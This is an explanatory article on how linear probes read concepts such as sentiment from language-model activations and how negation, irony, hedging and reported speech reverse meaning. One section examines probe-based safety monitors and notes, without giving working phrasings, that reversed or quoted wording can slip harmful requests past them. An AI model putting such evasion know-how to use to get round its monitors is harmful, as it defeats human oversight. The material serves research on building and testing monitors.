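# How linear concept representations handle negation, irony and reversed intent

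## Concept directions, probes and the problem of reversed meaning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. As it processes a passage, it computes long lists of numbers. A weighted sum of these numbers, compared with a threshold, often reveals whether the passage is favourable or hostile, whether a statement in it is true, or whether a request is harmful. This calculation is called a *linear read-out*. Read-outs take very little computation, and developers have begun to build them into *monitors*, detectors that run while a model is in use and flag text for review or blocking.

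Negation, sarcasm and reported speech are difficult for a weighted sum to handle because they change what a speaker means but leave most of the words unchanged. Four sentences about a film show the problem.

| Sentence | Favourable word | What the speaker vouches for |
|---|---|---|
| "The film was good" | good | The film was good |
| "The film was not good" | good | The film fell short of good |
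| "Great film, I want my two hours back" | great | The film was a waste of time |
| "Anna said the film was good" | good | Anna said so; the speaker's own view stays open |

All four examples contain a word of positive *valence*, which is how positive or negative something is. "Not" and sarcasm make the judgement negative, while "Anna said" attributes it to Anna, and both kinds of change count as a *reversal*. A read-out that tracked the favourable words would give the same answer for all four, whereas one that tracked the speaker's meaning would give a positive answer for the plain statement, a negative answer for the negated and sarcastic ones, and something in between or no answer for Anna's opinion.

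### Tokens, layers and activations

A model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers. At each layer, the model holds one vector of numbers for each token, called the token's *activation*. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so an activation halfway up the stack is a running total of what the lower layers computed for that token.

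Before the first layer, the vector for "good" contains no information about the rest of the sentence. Context enters through *attention*, which adds to a token's vector a weighted mixture of information from other tokens and from the token itself. In a toy example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026) with the tokens "refund", "order" and "please", the mixture for "please" is about 31% from "refund", 44% from "order" and 25% from "please" itself.

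In the usual text-generating models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, and its vectors do not change once computed. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this limitation with "the old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb. By the time the model reads "the boat", the activations at "old" and "man" are final, so only later positions can represent the corrected reading.

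The position of the read-out therefore matters for the film sentences. "Not" and "Anna said" come before "good", so the activation at "good" can already reflect the negation or the attribution. In "Great film, I want my two hours back", the model computes the activation at "Great" before it processes any sign of the complaint, so that activation can't reflect the complaint unless something earlier in the conversation signalled the sarcasm. A read-out at "back" can use information from the whole sentence.

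### Concepts as directions

A weighted sum is a sensible tool only if models store concepts in a suitable form. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that they do. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its present popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and give that paper's version as "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." Each activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the hypothesis holds for valence, the points move along a *concept direction* as texts go from bad to good, and a point's position along that direction measures how favourable the text is.

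The hypothesis is false as a claim about every feature, since some models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) say that the weaker claim, that some features are directions, has much better support, but that linear probes may be unreliable wherever it fails. Lee and colleagues are wary of the weaker claim because a defender can always reply that a failed case wasn't one of the "some". They would tie each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. A feature is then linearly represented if some set of weights and an offset keep the average error on that dataset below a stated tolerance. They also distinguish between whether a feature is readable from the activations and whether the model uses it to produce its output, which the literature tends to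 conflate. A probe can establish only that the feature is readable.

The dataset and the choice of feature in that definition both matter for reversal. A direction that works on plain reviews may not work on sarcastic ones. To illustrate the choice of feature, Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black disc" and "white disc" were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. Similarly, the valence of the words and the valence the speaker means are different features. A model could represent either or both as directions, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

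### Finding a direction

To find a direction, researchers pick a layer and collect texts with labels. The simplest method averages the activations of the texts that show the concept, averages those of the texts that don't, and subtracts. With $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ for the two averages, the direction is

$$v = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert}$$

where the division just scales it to length one. The other standard method is logistic regression, which treats

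$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

as the probability that activation $x$ shows the concept, and adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the labelled examples come out as probable as possible. A read-out with weights learned from labelled examples is a *linear probe*. The two methods can agree closely, as they did for the sentiment direction that Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found with film-review adjectives.

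A two-dimensional example shows how the method works and how it can fail. A hypothetical model's activations contain just two numbers. The first rises with favourable words and the second rises with the speaker's real approval. (Real activations are not separated this neatly.) The training set has four plain reviews, two favourable at (5, 3) and (3, 3) and two unfavourable at (−5, −3) and (−3, −3). The averages are (4, 3) and (−4, −3). Their difference is (8, 6), which has length 10, so the direction is (0.8, 0.6). The midpoint between the averages is the origin, so the threshold is zero. The review at (5, 3) scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 and the one at (3, 3) scores 4.2. The unfavourable reviews score −5.8 and −4.2, so all four training examples are classified correctly.

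"The film was not good" has a favourable word but an unfavourable meaning, which puts it at (4, −3). Its score is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4, which is wrongly positive. "The film was not bad", at (−4, 3), scores −1.4, which is also wrong. Logistic regression fitted to the four plain reviews still gives "not good" a positive score, with weights in a ratio between 4:3 and 1:1, depending on how heavily the fitting penalises large weights. Weights of (0, 1), which use only the speaker's meaning, would classify all six sentences correctly. But in plain reviews the words and the meaning agree, so the training data provide no basis for preferring one over the other.

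Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, deliberately produced this kind of failure in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They wanted a direction for grammatical number, and arranged the training sentences so that 95% of singular subjects were in simple phrases and 95% of plural subjects were in phrases with a relative clause. The difference-of-averages direction classified 93% of test sentences correctly when this pairing held, 50% when they removed it, and 6% when they reversed it, so it had mostly captured sentence structure. But grammatical number was also linearly readable. A method that accounted for sentence structure during training found a single direction at the same layer that was right 84.5% of the time with the pairing reversed. A probe's failure on reversed cases therefore does not, by itself, show that the model lacks the information.

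### From a read-out to a monitor

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind builds detectors for requests that seek help with cyberattacks. The team collects prompts labelled as attacks or harmless, runs them through the model, and records every token's activation at one middle layer. It then fits the probe's weights to the labels. For a new prompt, the probe scores each token with a weighted sum of its activation, and the monitor combines the scores into a single number, for instance by taking their mean or maximum. If that number exceeds a threshold, the system can step in before the model continues its answer. The best designs in the study add non-linear steps to the weighted sum. The findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

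Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones. The share of harmless prompts it flags is the *false positive rate*. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold with a formula that weighs false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The rarity of attacks helps explain this weighting. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the false positive rate is 1%, a million requests will contain 100 harmful ones and produce 9,999 false alarms.

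McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested probes on conversations that might lead to serious harm. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. On the hypothetical traffic above, a probe with that catch rate would flag 43 real cases along with roughly ten thousand false alarms, too many to justify blocking anyone on its score alone. But because the probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, it needs about a million times less compute than a language-model monitor of similar accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose it as a first filter that scores everything and passes conversations with intermediate scores to a larger model. Reversed meaning could be a serious problem for this arrangement, because the larger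 model never receives a reversed sentence that gets a confident score of the wrong sign.

Thresholds also transfer poorly from one kind of text to another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" is one of the harmless ones). A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts there caught only 19% to 34% of those in a second collection. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm. They picked up more than vocabulary, since they clearly beat a text-only classifier on XSTest, but that advantage shrank on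 the new prompts.

### Why a score near zero is not ignorance

Researchers often compare detectors without choosing a threshold, usually by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a detector with no information about the classes gives about 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the scores separate the classes well but rank them in the wrong order, so flipping the sign of every score turns an AUROC of 0.05 into 0.95.

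A formula that Tsatsos derives makes the symmetry plain. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal spread, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d'$ is the distance from the average negative score up to the average positive score, in units of the spread, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2.3. An AUROC of 0.05 corresponds to about −2.3, the same gap upside down.

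An average can hide such an inversion. In the two-dimensional example, the AUROC is 1 on the four plain reviews and 0 on "not good" and "not bad". Across all six sentences, eight of the nine comparisons between a positive and a negative sentence are correct, so the AUROC is 0.89, which many evaluators would accept. Tests of reversal therefore need to report results for the reversed texts separately. Ideally, they also use *matched pairs*, texts that differ only in the property being tested.

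If a monitor for harmful intent follows the wording of a text instead of its meaning, it may pass a harmful request phrased as disapproval, a joke or someone else's opinion. It may also flag a threat quoted in order to report it, or a warning full of alarming words. The practical questions are how often monitors trained on plain examples make these errors, and whether reversed wording only makes their scores noisier or reliably pushes them across the threshold. The failures appear below by class, such as negated, ironic or quoted text, with harmless sentences like the film reviews as examples, because a list of working phrasings would mainly help people evade monitors.

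## What negation, hedging, irony and reported speech do to meaning

In a sentence about a film, the word "good" has a positive value that the rest of the sentence can alter. "Not good" changes its sign, "rather good" changes its size, and "Anna said it was good" changes whose opinion it is. The *composed value* of a phrase is its value after all such devices have been applied.

Adding up the values of the words in a passage does not give the value of the whole. Polanyi and Zaenen, in *Contextual Valence Shifters* (2006), quote a passage from *The Economist* on deregulating the power industry that has six negative words and four positive ones, yet readers take its writer to favour deregulation. They gave words values on a scale with three positive and three negative steps, so that "clever" starts at +2 and "suspicious" at −2, and wrote rules for *valence shifters*, words and constructions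 that change the value of what stands near them. They concede that the scale is crude, but it is still useful because each rule is a definite claim about what a shifter does, and some of these claims turn out to be wrong.

### Negation

Their rule for "not" reverses the sign of a word's score and keeps its size. "Clever" is +2, so "not clever" is −2, and "never", "none" and "nobody" work the same way. "John is not home" expresses no attitude, so it stays at 0. For the film, the rule gives −2 for "not good" and +2 for "not bad".

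The rule in effect treats "not good" as a synonym of "bad", but the two differ logically. Two statements are *contradictory* if exactly one of them must be true, like "the film was good" and "it is not the case that the film was good". They are *contrary* if they can't both be true but can both be false, like "the film was good" and "the film was bad", which are both false of a middling film. Suppose "good" covers +1 and above, "bad" covers −1 and below, and a middling film sits at 0. Then "not good", read strictly, covers 0 and everything below it, so it includes middling films as well as bad ones.

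In practice people usually hear "not good" as "bad". Horn, in *The Singular Square*, explains this as an inference with an unstated premise:

$$
\begin{array}{ll}
\text{good} \lor \text{bad} & \text{(assumed)}\\
\neg\,\text{good} & \text{(said)}\\
\hline
\text{bad} & \text{(understood)}
\end{array}
$$

The inference is valid, but the first line is only an assumption, which hearers supply when a middling verdict doesn't seem possible. The effect is also lopsided. In French, hearers take "Pierre n'est pas gentil" (Pierre isn't nice) to mean that Pierre is nasty, but they don't take "Pierre n'est pas méchant" (Pierre isn't nasty) to mean that he is nice. Horn attributes the difference to politeness. Speakers avoid stating criticism directly, so hearers have reason to take a mild negative as a strong one, and speakers have less reason to disguise praise.

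"Not bad" can suggest that the film was not good either, which puts the evaluation near zero. It can also mean that the film was very good, especially in "not bad at all!", which Horn attributes to a taboo on open praise. The sign-reversing rule is therefore roughly right about "not good", because of an unstated assumption, but no single output is right for "not bad". Polanyi and Zaenen count "not stupid" as a positive evaluation. Horn's asymmetry predicts a weaker one, and determining how much weaker would require ratings by readers.

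A sign-reversing rule has more trouble with multiple negations. Reversing a sign twice restores the original, so the rule treats "not unhappy" as equal to "happy", when it is actually a weaker claim. This is why people say "She was happy, or at least not unhappy", while the same sentence with the two descriptions swapped sounds wrong. "Unhappy" is a contrary of "happy", so a person who is not unhappy may be neither. Prefixes like "un-" also carry an expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) observes that a failed comedy can be unfunny but a successful tragedy can't, although neither makes people laugh.

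A reader also has to work out the *scope* of a negation, the part of the sentence that it applies to. The encyclopedia gives this pair:

- "With no job will I be happy" means that no job would make me happy.
- "With no job I will be happy" means that unemployment would.

A negated sentence can have two meanings. "She didn't marry him because he's poor" can mean that she didn't marry him, because he's poor, or that she did marry him, but for some other reason. Intonation can separate these readings in speech, but plain text has none. Polanyi and Zaenen avoid the problem in their rules by assuming that a negation always covers its whole clause, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

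Some negations don't reverse the sentiment of the word they negate. "The film wasn't good, it was superb" rejects "good" as too weak, so the sentence is more positive than "The film was good." Linguists call this *metalinguistic negation*. Replacing "not" with a prefix helps distinguish it from ordinary negation. "I'm not happy with the plan, I'm ecstatic" makes sense, but "I'm unhappy with the plan, I'm ecstatic" does not, because a prefix can't be used to reject a word in this way. Nothing before the comma in the film sentence shows which kind of negation it is, so a model's activation at "good" can't yet reflect whether the verdict is negative or very positive.

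#### "I don't think"

Taken literally, "I don't think the film was good" reports the absence of an opinion, and someone who never saw the film could say it truthfully. Hearers nearly always take it to mean "I think the film was not good". Linguists call this *neg-raising*, since the negation appears in a higher clause than the one it seems to belong to. The standard explanation, from the linguist Renate Bartsch in 1973, is the same inference as before with a different assumption. With $T(p)$ for "the speaker thinks that $p$":

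$$
\begin{array}{ll}
T(p) \lor T(\neg p) & \text{(assumed: the speaker has a view)}\\
\neg\,T(p) & \text{(said)}\\
\hline
T(\neg p) & \text{(understood)}
\end{array}
$$

The explanation does not predict which verbs allow the shifted reading. "I'm not certain the film was good" leaves open whether it was, though certainty is as much a state of mind as thinking is. The German and Dutch verbs for "hope" allow the shifted reading, but the English one usually doesn't. Horn concludes that the inference alone isn't enough to explain neg-raising, and reports that Chris Collins and Paul Postal go further and treat it as a rule of grammar. On either account, "I don't think the film was good" has a negative composed value. It may be a little softer than the direct version, since a grammarian whom Horn cites noticed in 1928 that moving the "not" often tones a denial down.

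#### Negation without a negative word

"The film failed to entertain" contains no "not", so its grammatical *polarity* (whether a sentence affirms or negates) is affirmative, yet it denies that the film was entertaining. More than a thousand English verbs can shift meaning in this way, and most are far less common than "not". Nouns can do it too. Polanyi and Zaenen score "failure to succeed" as negative even though "succeed" is a positive word.

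"Fail" also adds a judgement that "not" does not. "He stayed around" and "He failed to leave" can describe the same evening, but the second implies that somebody expected him to go and that his staying was unwelcome. The judgement comes from "fail", because "leave" has no positive or negative value to reverse. Similarly, "barely" turns the mildly positive "sufficient" into a complaint by implying that someone hoped for better. A system that only looked for negative words and flipped the value of what followed would miss these effects.

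### Hedging

"The film may be good" and "the film was good" use the same positive word, but the first expresses much less *speaker commitment*, the degree to which a speaker vouches for what the words say. *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020) lists "may be good", "was good" and "was not good" as three phrases that a system should interpret differently, even though "may" and "not" have little valence of their own.

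Polanyi and Zaenen assign a value of 0 to evaluative words in situations introduced by modal words such as "may", "should" and "would", because the writer does not present those situations as actual. For example, "terrible" counts against Mary in "Mary is a terrible person" but not in "If Mary were a terrible person, she would be mean to her dogs". They apply the rule to a film review, adapted from a real one, that opens "This film should be brilliant", praises the characters, including a happy, wonderful man with a sweet wife, and ends by calling the film a failure. A plain word count finds eleven positive words and one negative. In their scoring, "should" cancels "brilliant" and the praise for the characters that follows from it. They also exclude the positive words about the man and his wife because those words describe people in the story. "However" turns "great plot" into −1 and "failure"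 adds another −1, for a total of −2.

The scoring works for the review, but setting hedged values to zero is too crude as a general rule. "The film would have been good with a different lead" implies that the film wasn't good, so the composed value is below zero. Polanyi and Zaenen similarly note that readers of their conditional about Mary tend to think she isn't terrible at all, but they still score it 0. "May be good" is also a little more encouraging than saying nothing.

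Adverbs such as "rather" and "deeply" change how much merit or fault a speaker claims, but not the speaker's commitment to the claim. In the same scheme, "efficient" scores +2 and "rather efficient" +1, while "deeply" moves "suspicious" from −2 to −3. Modals such as "may" can seem to lower a value just as "rather" does, but they weaken the commitment. If "may" counted as half-strength, "may be good" would score half of +2, or +1, the same as "rather good". But if the film turned out to be dreadful, only the person who called it rather good would have been wrong. A system that needs to capture this difference has to record commitment separately from valence.

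### Irony

When someone walks out of a tedious film and says "Great film", the *displayed valence* (that of the words themselves) is positive, but the *intended valence* (what the speaker means to convey) is negative. No word like "not" marks the change. Theorists disagree about what kind of change it is, and the disagreement matters for anyone looking for traces of irony in a model.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of irony in 1975. The listener sees that the speaker can't believe the literal meaning of the sentence, assumes that the speaker is still trying to communicate something, and settles on the most obviously related claim, which is the opposite. On this account, irony flips the sign of the literal meaning, so "Great film" means that the film was bad.

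Grice later found a problem with this. If someone points at a car with a smashed window and says, "Look, that car has all its windows intact," the opposite is plainly true, but the remark baffles people instead of coming across as irony. Grice concluded that irony must also express a feeling or a judgement. Some ironic remarks also can't be understood by taking their opposite. "So when does the sequel come out?" can be ironic on the way out of the cinema, but a question makes no claim, so there is no opposite for the speaker to mean. Someone who says "I do like a film with an ending" about one that simply stopped is being ironic, but also sincerely means what they say.

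Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed in 1981 that an ironic speaker is echoing someone. *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony* (Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber, 1984) summarises the theory as saying that the speaker mentions the literal meaning and expresses an attitude towards it. This explains the examples here without assuming that the speaker means the opposite of the words. If a friend had promised a great film, a speaker who says "Great film" is ridiculing the friend's verdict. The question about the sequel echoes the idea that anybody would want one, and the remark about endings echoes a reasonable standard that the film did not meet.

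Unlike Grice's account, the echo account predicts that people will perceive irony only if there is an earlier thought or remark for it to echo. Jorgensen and colleagues, including Sperber, whose own theory was being tested, used a reading-comprehension task to check this and judged the opposite-meaning theory inadequate. However, *On Irony and Negation* (Giora, 1995) describes the echo theory as saying that the echoed opinion may be specific or imaginary. If imaginary opinions count, a defender can nearly always find something to echo, which makes the prediction harder to disprove.

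Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the Pretense Theory of Irony*, replied that an ironic speaker pretends to be an injudicious person talking to an uninformed audience, and expects the real audience to see through the act. Someone who says "Great film" ironically is speaking as an easily pleased fan, and could ask about the sequel in the same character. Pretence can therefore include questions as well as statements, and it doesn't need an earlier remark to echo. The contempt comes from the choice of character. Garmendia (2018), in *Irony as Pretence*, describes it as a hostile or derogatory attitude towards what the speaker pretends. Later theorists have combined echo with pretence, and Popa-Wyatt (2014) distinguishes weak and strong versions of the combination.

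On both the echo account and the pretence account, "great" keeps its positive value, but that value belongs to the over-optimistic friend or the invented fan, and the speaker adds a negative attitude of their own. Irony is then much like reported speech without the word "said". If a language model handled irony this way, a positive value could remain readable in its activations even after it had recognised the irony.

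Writing about sarcasm in 2012, the philosopher Elisabeth Camp returned to the idea of inversion but allowed that sarcasm can invert much more than a statement's content. "Thanks so much for recommending it" makes no claim that could be inverted. It presents the speaker as grateful, and sarcasm turns the gratitude into a reproach. The question about the sequel presents the speaker as eager, and sarcasm turns the eagerness into dread. On this account, sarcasm does reverse a sign, but it is the sign of an attitude that the remark evokes, which may not correspond to any valenced word in it. Camp also describes sarcasm that targets a single expression. In "The thrilling third hour put me to sleep", only "thrilling" is inverted, and the speaker really did fall asleep. Sarcasm therefore has a scope, as negation does, but the grammar doesn't mark where it begins or ends.

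A rule over words can sometimes catch irony when the sentence itself contains a clash. In "The very brilliant organizer failed to solve the problem", Polanyi and Zaenen use "failed" to flip "very brilliant" from +3 to −3, add −1 for the failure itself, and set "solve the problem" to zero, for a total of −4. But a clash is weak evidence of irony, since people sometimes report a brilliant organiser's failure with sincere surprise. Adding "even" at the front favours the sincere reading and changes their score to −1. "Great film, I want my two hours back" contains a similar clash. "Great film" on its own does not, so a reader needs to know something about the film or the speaker to tell whether it is ironic.

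People disagree about what a speaker feels even with that kind of knowledge. Chun, Sussman and colleagues (2026), in *CEI*, wrote 300 short scenes that each end in a sarcastic, polite, evasive or otherwise indirect remark, and had three trained annotators choose the speaker's main emotion from a list of eight. All three agreed on only 14% of the scenes. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, ran from 0.06 to 0.25 depending on the type of remark. All three chose sadness for "Well, that went... great", said after a programmer's mistake had wiped out most of a team's day of work. For a sibling's "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go; I can make dinner again", they chose sadness, surprise and joy. Some of the disagreement comes from the long list of labels, since annotators who choose anger and sadness still agree that the speaker is unhappy,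 but those who choose sadness and joy don't agree even on that. Some remarks may therefore have no agreed intended valence for a read-out to match.

### Reported speech

A speaker can *use* a word or only *mention* it. "The film was great" uses "great" to praise the film, while "The poster has the word 'great' on it" mentions the word without praising anything. In a direct quotation such as "Anna said, 'The film was great'", Anna uses the word and the speaker only mentions it. In "Anna said that the film was great", the speaker may be paraphrasing, but the praise is still Anna's.

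Mohammad gives an example in which Drew says that Jamie could not stop gushing about the new episode of *Game of Thrones*. A good system should deduce that Jamie liked the episode, but not that Drew did. It is often less clear whose feeling a sentence expresses. If Sarah says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis, the sentence doesn't show whether she is grieving or reading the news.

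Attribution leaves valence intact. "Anna said the film was good" still expresses a fully positive opinion, held by Anna, whereas "The film was not good" need not imply that anyone in the conversation thinks the film good. In the +2 notation, Anna holds +2 and the speaker holds 0, and if the speaker adds "and she's right", the speaker's value becomes +2 as well. Polanyi and Zaenen therefore keep a separate total for each person or group whose opinion is expressed. In their example, power companies argue that they performed well while the public remembers "miserable rotten nights". With a single total, the two views could cancel out and the text would be classed as neutral, although it reports one favourable opinion and one unfavourable one.

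#### What survives under "said" and "knows"

The choice of verb decides how much the speaker vouches for. Lauri Karttunen's work on this concerns *presuppositions*, the things that a sentence takes for granted. "The director has stopped making bad films" asserts that the bad films have ended and takes for granted that there were some. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on presupposition, lists "stop" among the standard triggers, along with "know", which takes for granted whatever follows it. Karttunen (1973), in *Presuppositions of Compound Sentences*, asked what happens to a presupposition when its sentence becomes part of a longer one. He sorted the surrounding words into three groups:

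- *Plugs* block every presupposition of the sentence inside them. They are mostly verbs of saying, such as "say", "tell", "promise" and "accuse".
- *Holes* let every presupposition through. They include "know", "regret", "manage" and ordinary "not".
- *Filters* block some presuppositions under certain conditions. They are "if", "and" and "or".

The sentence about the director shows the effect.

| Sentence | Group | Does the speaker accept that there were bad films? |
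|---|---|---|
| "Anna said the director has stopped making bad films" | Plug | No |
| "Anna regrets that the director has stopped making bad films" | Hole | Yes |
| "The director has not stopped making bad films" | Hole | Yes |
| "If the director ever made bad films, she has stopped making them" | Filter | No |
| "If the reviews are honest, the director has stopped making bad films" | Filter | Yes |

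In the sentence with "not", the negation applies to the claim that the director has stopped but leaves the insult about the earlier films in place. A sign-reversing rule would not capture this limit.

Karttunen's condition for "if" is exact enough to write down. Take a sentence "If $A$, then $B$", where $B$ presupposes $C$. The whole sentence presupposes $C$ too, unless there is a set $X$ of assumed background facts such that

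$$X \cup \{A\} \models C$$

that is, unless $A$ and the background facts together guarantee $C$. The background may be empty, but it must not guarantee $C$ by itself or rule out $A$. "And" follows the same condition, and "or" follows it with the negation of $A$ in place of $A$. The background facts make the outcome depend on the speaker. Take "If she trained at that studio, she has stopped making bad films". A speaker who thinks that everyone from that studio starts out making bad films is not committed to this director having made any. A speaker with no such belief is. Karttunen drew the conclusion that a compound sentence has no fixed set of presuppositions until one says what its speaker takes for granted.

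A hole commits the speaker to what its complement presupposes, but not necessarily to the complement itself. For example, "be possible" is a hole, and "It is possible that the director has stopped making bad films" commits the speaker to the claim that the director used to make bad films, but not to the claim that the director has stopped. "Know" commits the speaker to more because it presupposes its own complement. In "Anna knows the film was bad", both Anna and the speaker believe the film was bad. If the sentence is negated to "Anna doesn't know the film was bad", only the speaker is still committed to that belief.

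The boundaries between the groups are not sharp. Plugs let presuppositions through when the speaker is the one performing the act, so "I ask you to stop making bad films" does imply that the listener has made some. "Anna told me that Paul ruined the film" leaves the speaker neutral, but "Anna told me who ruined the film" takes for granted that somebody did. Karttunen had no explanation for this contrast. He found verbs like "believe" and "hope" the hardest to classify. His informants disagreed about whether "Bill believes that Fred has stopped" doing something implies that Fred ever did it. Karttunen classed these verbs as plugs but admitted that he wasn't convinced. Singh (2020) still presents plugs, holes and filters as the standard description of the problem. Karttunen has become more critical of the field's habits, and in *Presupposition* (2016) he describes a "veritable zoo" of triggers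 that his generation had assumed were all of one kind.

Attribution also combines with the other devices, and order matters when it does. "Anna said the film was not good" gives Anna a negative view, while "Anna didn't say the film was good" gives her no view at all, though it may hint at one. If Anna's own "Great film" was sarcastic, then a faithful quotation of it passes on her words with the wrong valence, and only someone who heard her tone can put it right. How much a reader needs beyond the words varies a good deal from device to device:

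| Device | Film example | What changes | What a reader must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain negation | "The film was not good" | Sign, and often size | The scope of "not", and whether a middling verdict is an option |
| Understatement | "Not bad" | Sign, with a size from near zero to very high | The speaker's tone and habits |
| Metalinguistic negation | "It wasn't good, it was superb" | Size | The correction that follows |
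| Neg-raising | "I don't think it was good" | Sign, sometimes with a smaller size | Whether the speaker has formed a view |
| Negation without a negative word | "It failed to entertain" | Sign, with an added complaint | The meaning of the verb and what people expected |
| Weakener | "Rather good" | Size | The meaning of the adverb |
| Modal | "It may be good" | Speaker commitment | Whether the speaker presents the situation as actual |
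| Irony | "Great film" | Sign for Grice and Camp; owner on the echo and pretence accounts | What the film was like, and what someone hoped or claimed |
| Report with "said" | "Anna said it was good" | Owner | Whether the speaker agrees with Anna |
| Report with "knows" | "Anna knows it was bad" | Owner: the speaker holds the view as well as Anna | That "know" presupposes what follows it |

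## How people rate and process negated and hedged phrases

Researchers have tested whether "not good" means "bad" by asking people to rate negated phrases, timing their responses and recording their brain activity as they read. With adjectives like "good", people usually place the negated phrase between the middle of the scale and the opposite word, so "not good" is rated as negative but less negative than "bad". Researchers agree less about the first second of reading, when the negated word often seems to affect people much as it would without the "not".

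### Reversing and shifting

Early sentiment software used one of two rules. If $s(w)$ is the score of a word on a scale from −1 to 1, the *reversing* rule is

$$s(\text{not } w) = -s(w)$$

and the *shifting* rule is

$$s(\text{not } w) = s(w) - \text{sign}(s(w)) \times b$$

where $b$ is a fixed amount and the sign is +1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative one, so that the score always moves towards the other side. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Linguistically Regularized LSTM for Sentiment Classification*, trace the first rule to Polanyi and Zaenen, among others, and the second to work by Maite Taboada and colleagues in 2011.

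The table applies both rules with $b$ set to 0.9. The score for "good" comes from human ratings, while the score for "excellent" is made up for illustration.

| Word | Score | After reversing | After shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.556 | −0.556 | −0.344 |
| excellent | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

Ratings of a large number of negated phrases fit neither the rule that negation reverses a word's score nor the rule that it shifts the score. Reversing makes "not excellent" much worse than "not good", while shifting makes it milder. Shifting seems more sensible in this case, since a film that isn't excellent may still be good.

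### Ratings of negated phrases

The score for "good" comes from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017). They collected ratings for 1,621 common positive and negative words and 1,586 phrases that combine those words with 64 modifiers, such as "not", "might be" and "fairly". Online annotators saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's score is the share of times they picked it as most positive minus the share of times they picked it as most negative, so shares of 60% and 10% would give a score of 0.5.

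Each term appeared in about eight sets of four, and ten people judged each set. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad split the responses in half at random and scored each half separately, the scores from the two halves had a correlation of 0.98. They also estimated that the smallest difference people can reliably perceive is about 0.07.

The next table gives the average change in score from adding a modifier to a clearly positive or clearly negative word. A dash means no separate figure was reported.

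| Modifier | Change to positive words | Change to negative words |
|---|---|---|
| All negators | −0.926 | +0.791 |
| "will not be" | −1.066 | – |
| "not" | −0.959 | +0.735 |
| "may not" | −0.758 | – |
| "never" | −0.650 | – |
| All modals | −0.317 | +0.238 |
| "would have been" | −0.491 | – |
| "may be" | −0.300 | +0.169 |
| "can" | −0.208 | +0.200 |

As expected, negation lowered the scores of 264 of the 265 positive phrases and raised the scores of all 71 negative ones. The scores of strong words changed more than those of weak words, which contradicts a fixed shift, but much less than a reversal requires.

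The effect of negation depends on both the negator and the word it negates. "Good", "easy" and "better" have similar scores of 0.556, 0.598 and 0.486. With "never" in front, they score −0.542, −0.112 and +0.666. Reversing the sign of the word's score is almost exactly right for "never good" but off by more than a point for "never better", which people say when things are at their best. No rule based only on the negator and the word's score could get all three right, because words with nearly the same score end up as much as 1.2 points apart when negated.

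If "not" shifted "good" by the average amount for positive words, "not good" would score about −0.40. An equally strong negative word, shifted by the average for negative words, would rise only to +0.18, close to the actual score of 0.194 for "did not harm". The difference is in the direction that Horn's politeness account predicts, with negated criticism ending up weaker than negated praise. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different sets of words. The scale's zero is also relative, since it marks terms that annotators picked equally often as most positive and most negative, which depends on the other terms on the list.

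Qian and colleagues built a similar asymmetry into a neural sentiment classifier, based on the observation that "not" makes "good" negative but makes "bad" only neutral. Their system learns a separate table of numbers for each negator. The table converts the classifier's sentiment probabilities (very negative, negative, neutral and so on) for the neighbouring text into probabilities for the negated text. "Not" can therefore affect praise and criticism differently, and "never" can have different effects from "not".

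#### Hedges

Polanyi and Zaenen's rule that modals set the value to zero is too strong for most modals. Subtracting the average effect of "may be" from the score for "good" leaves 0.26, which is still positive. The rule is closest to correct for "would have been", which leaves 0.07. These annotators saw the phrase on its own, without a continuation such as "with a different lead" that would make the verdict clearly negative.

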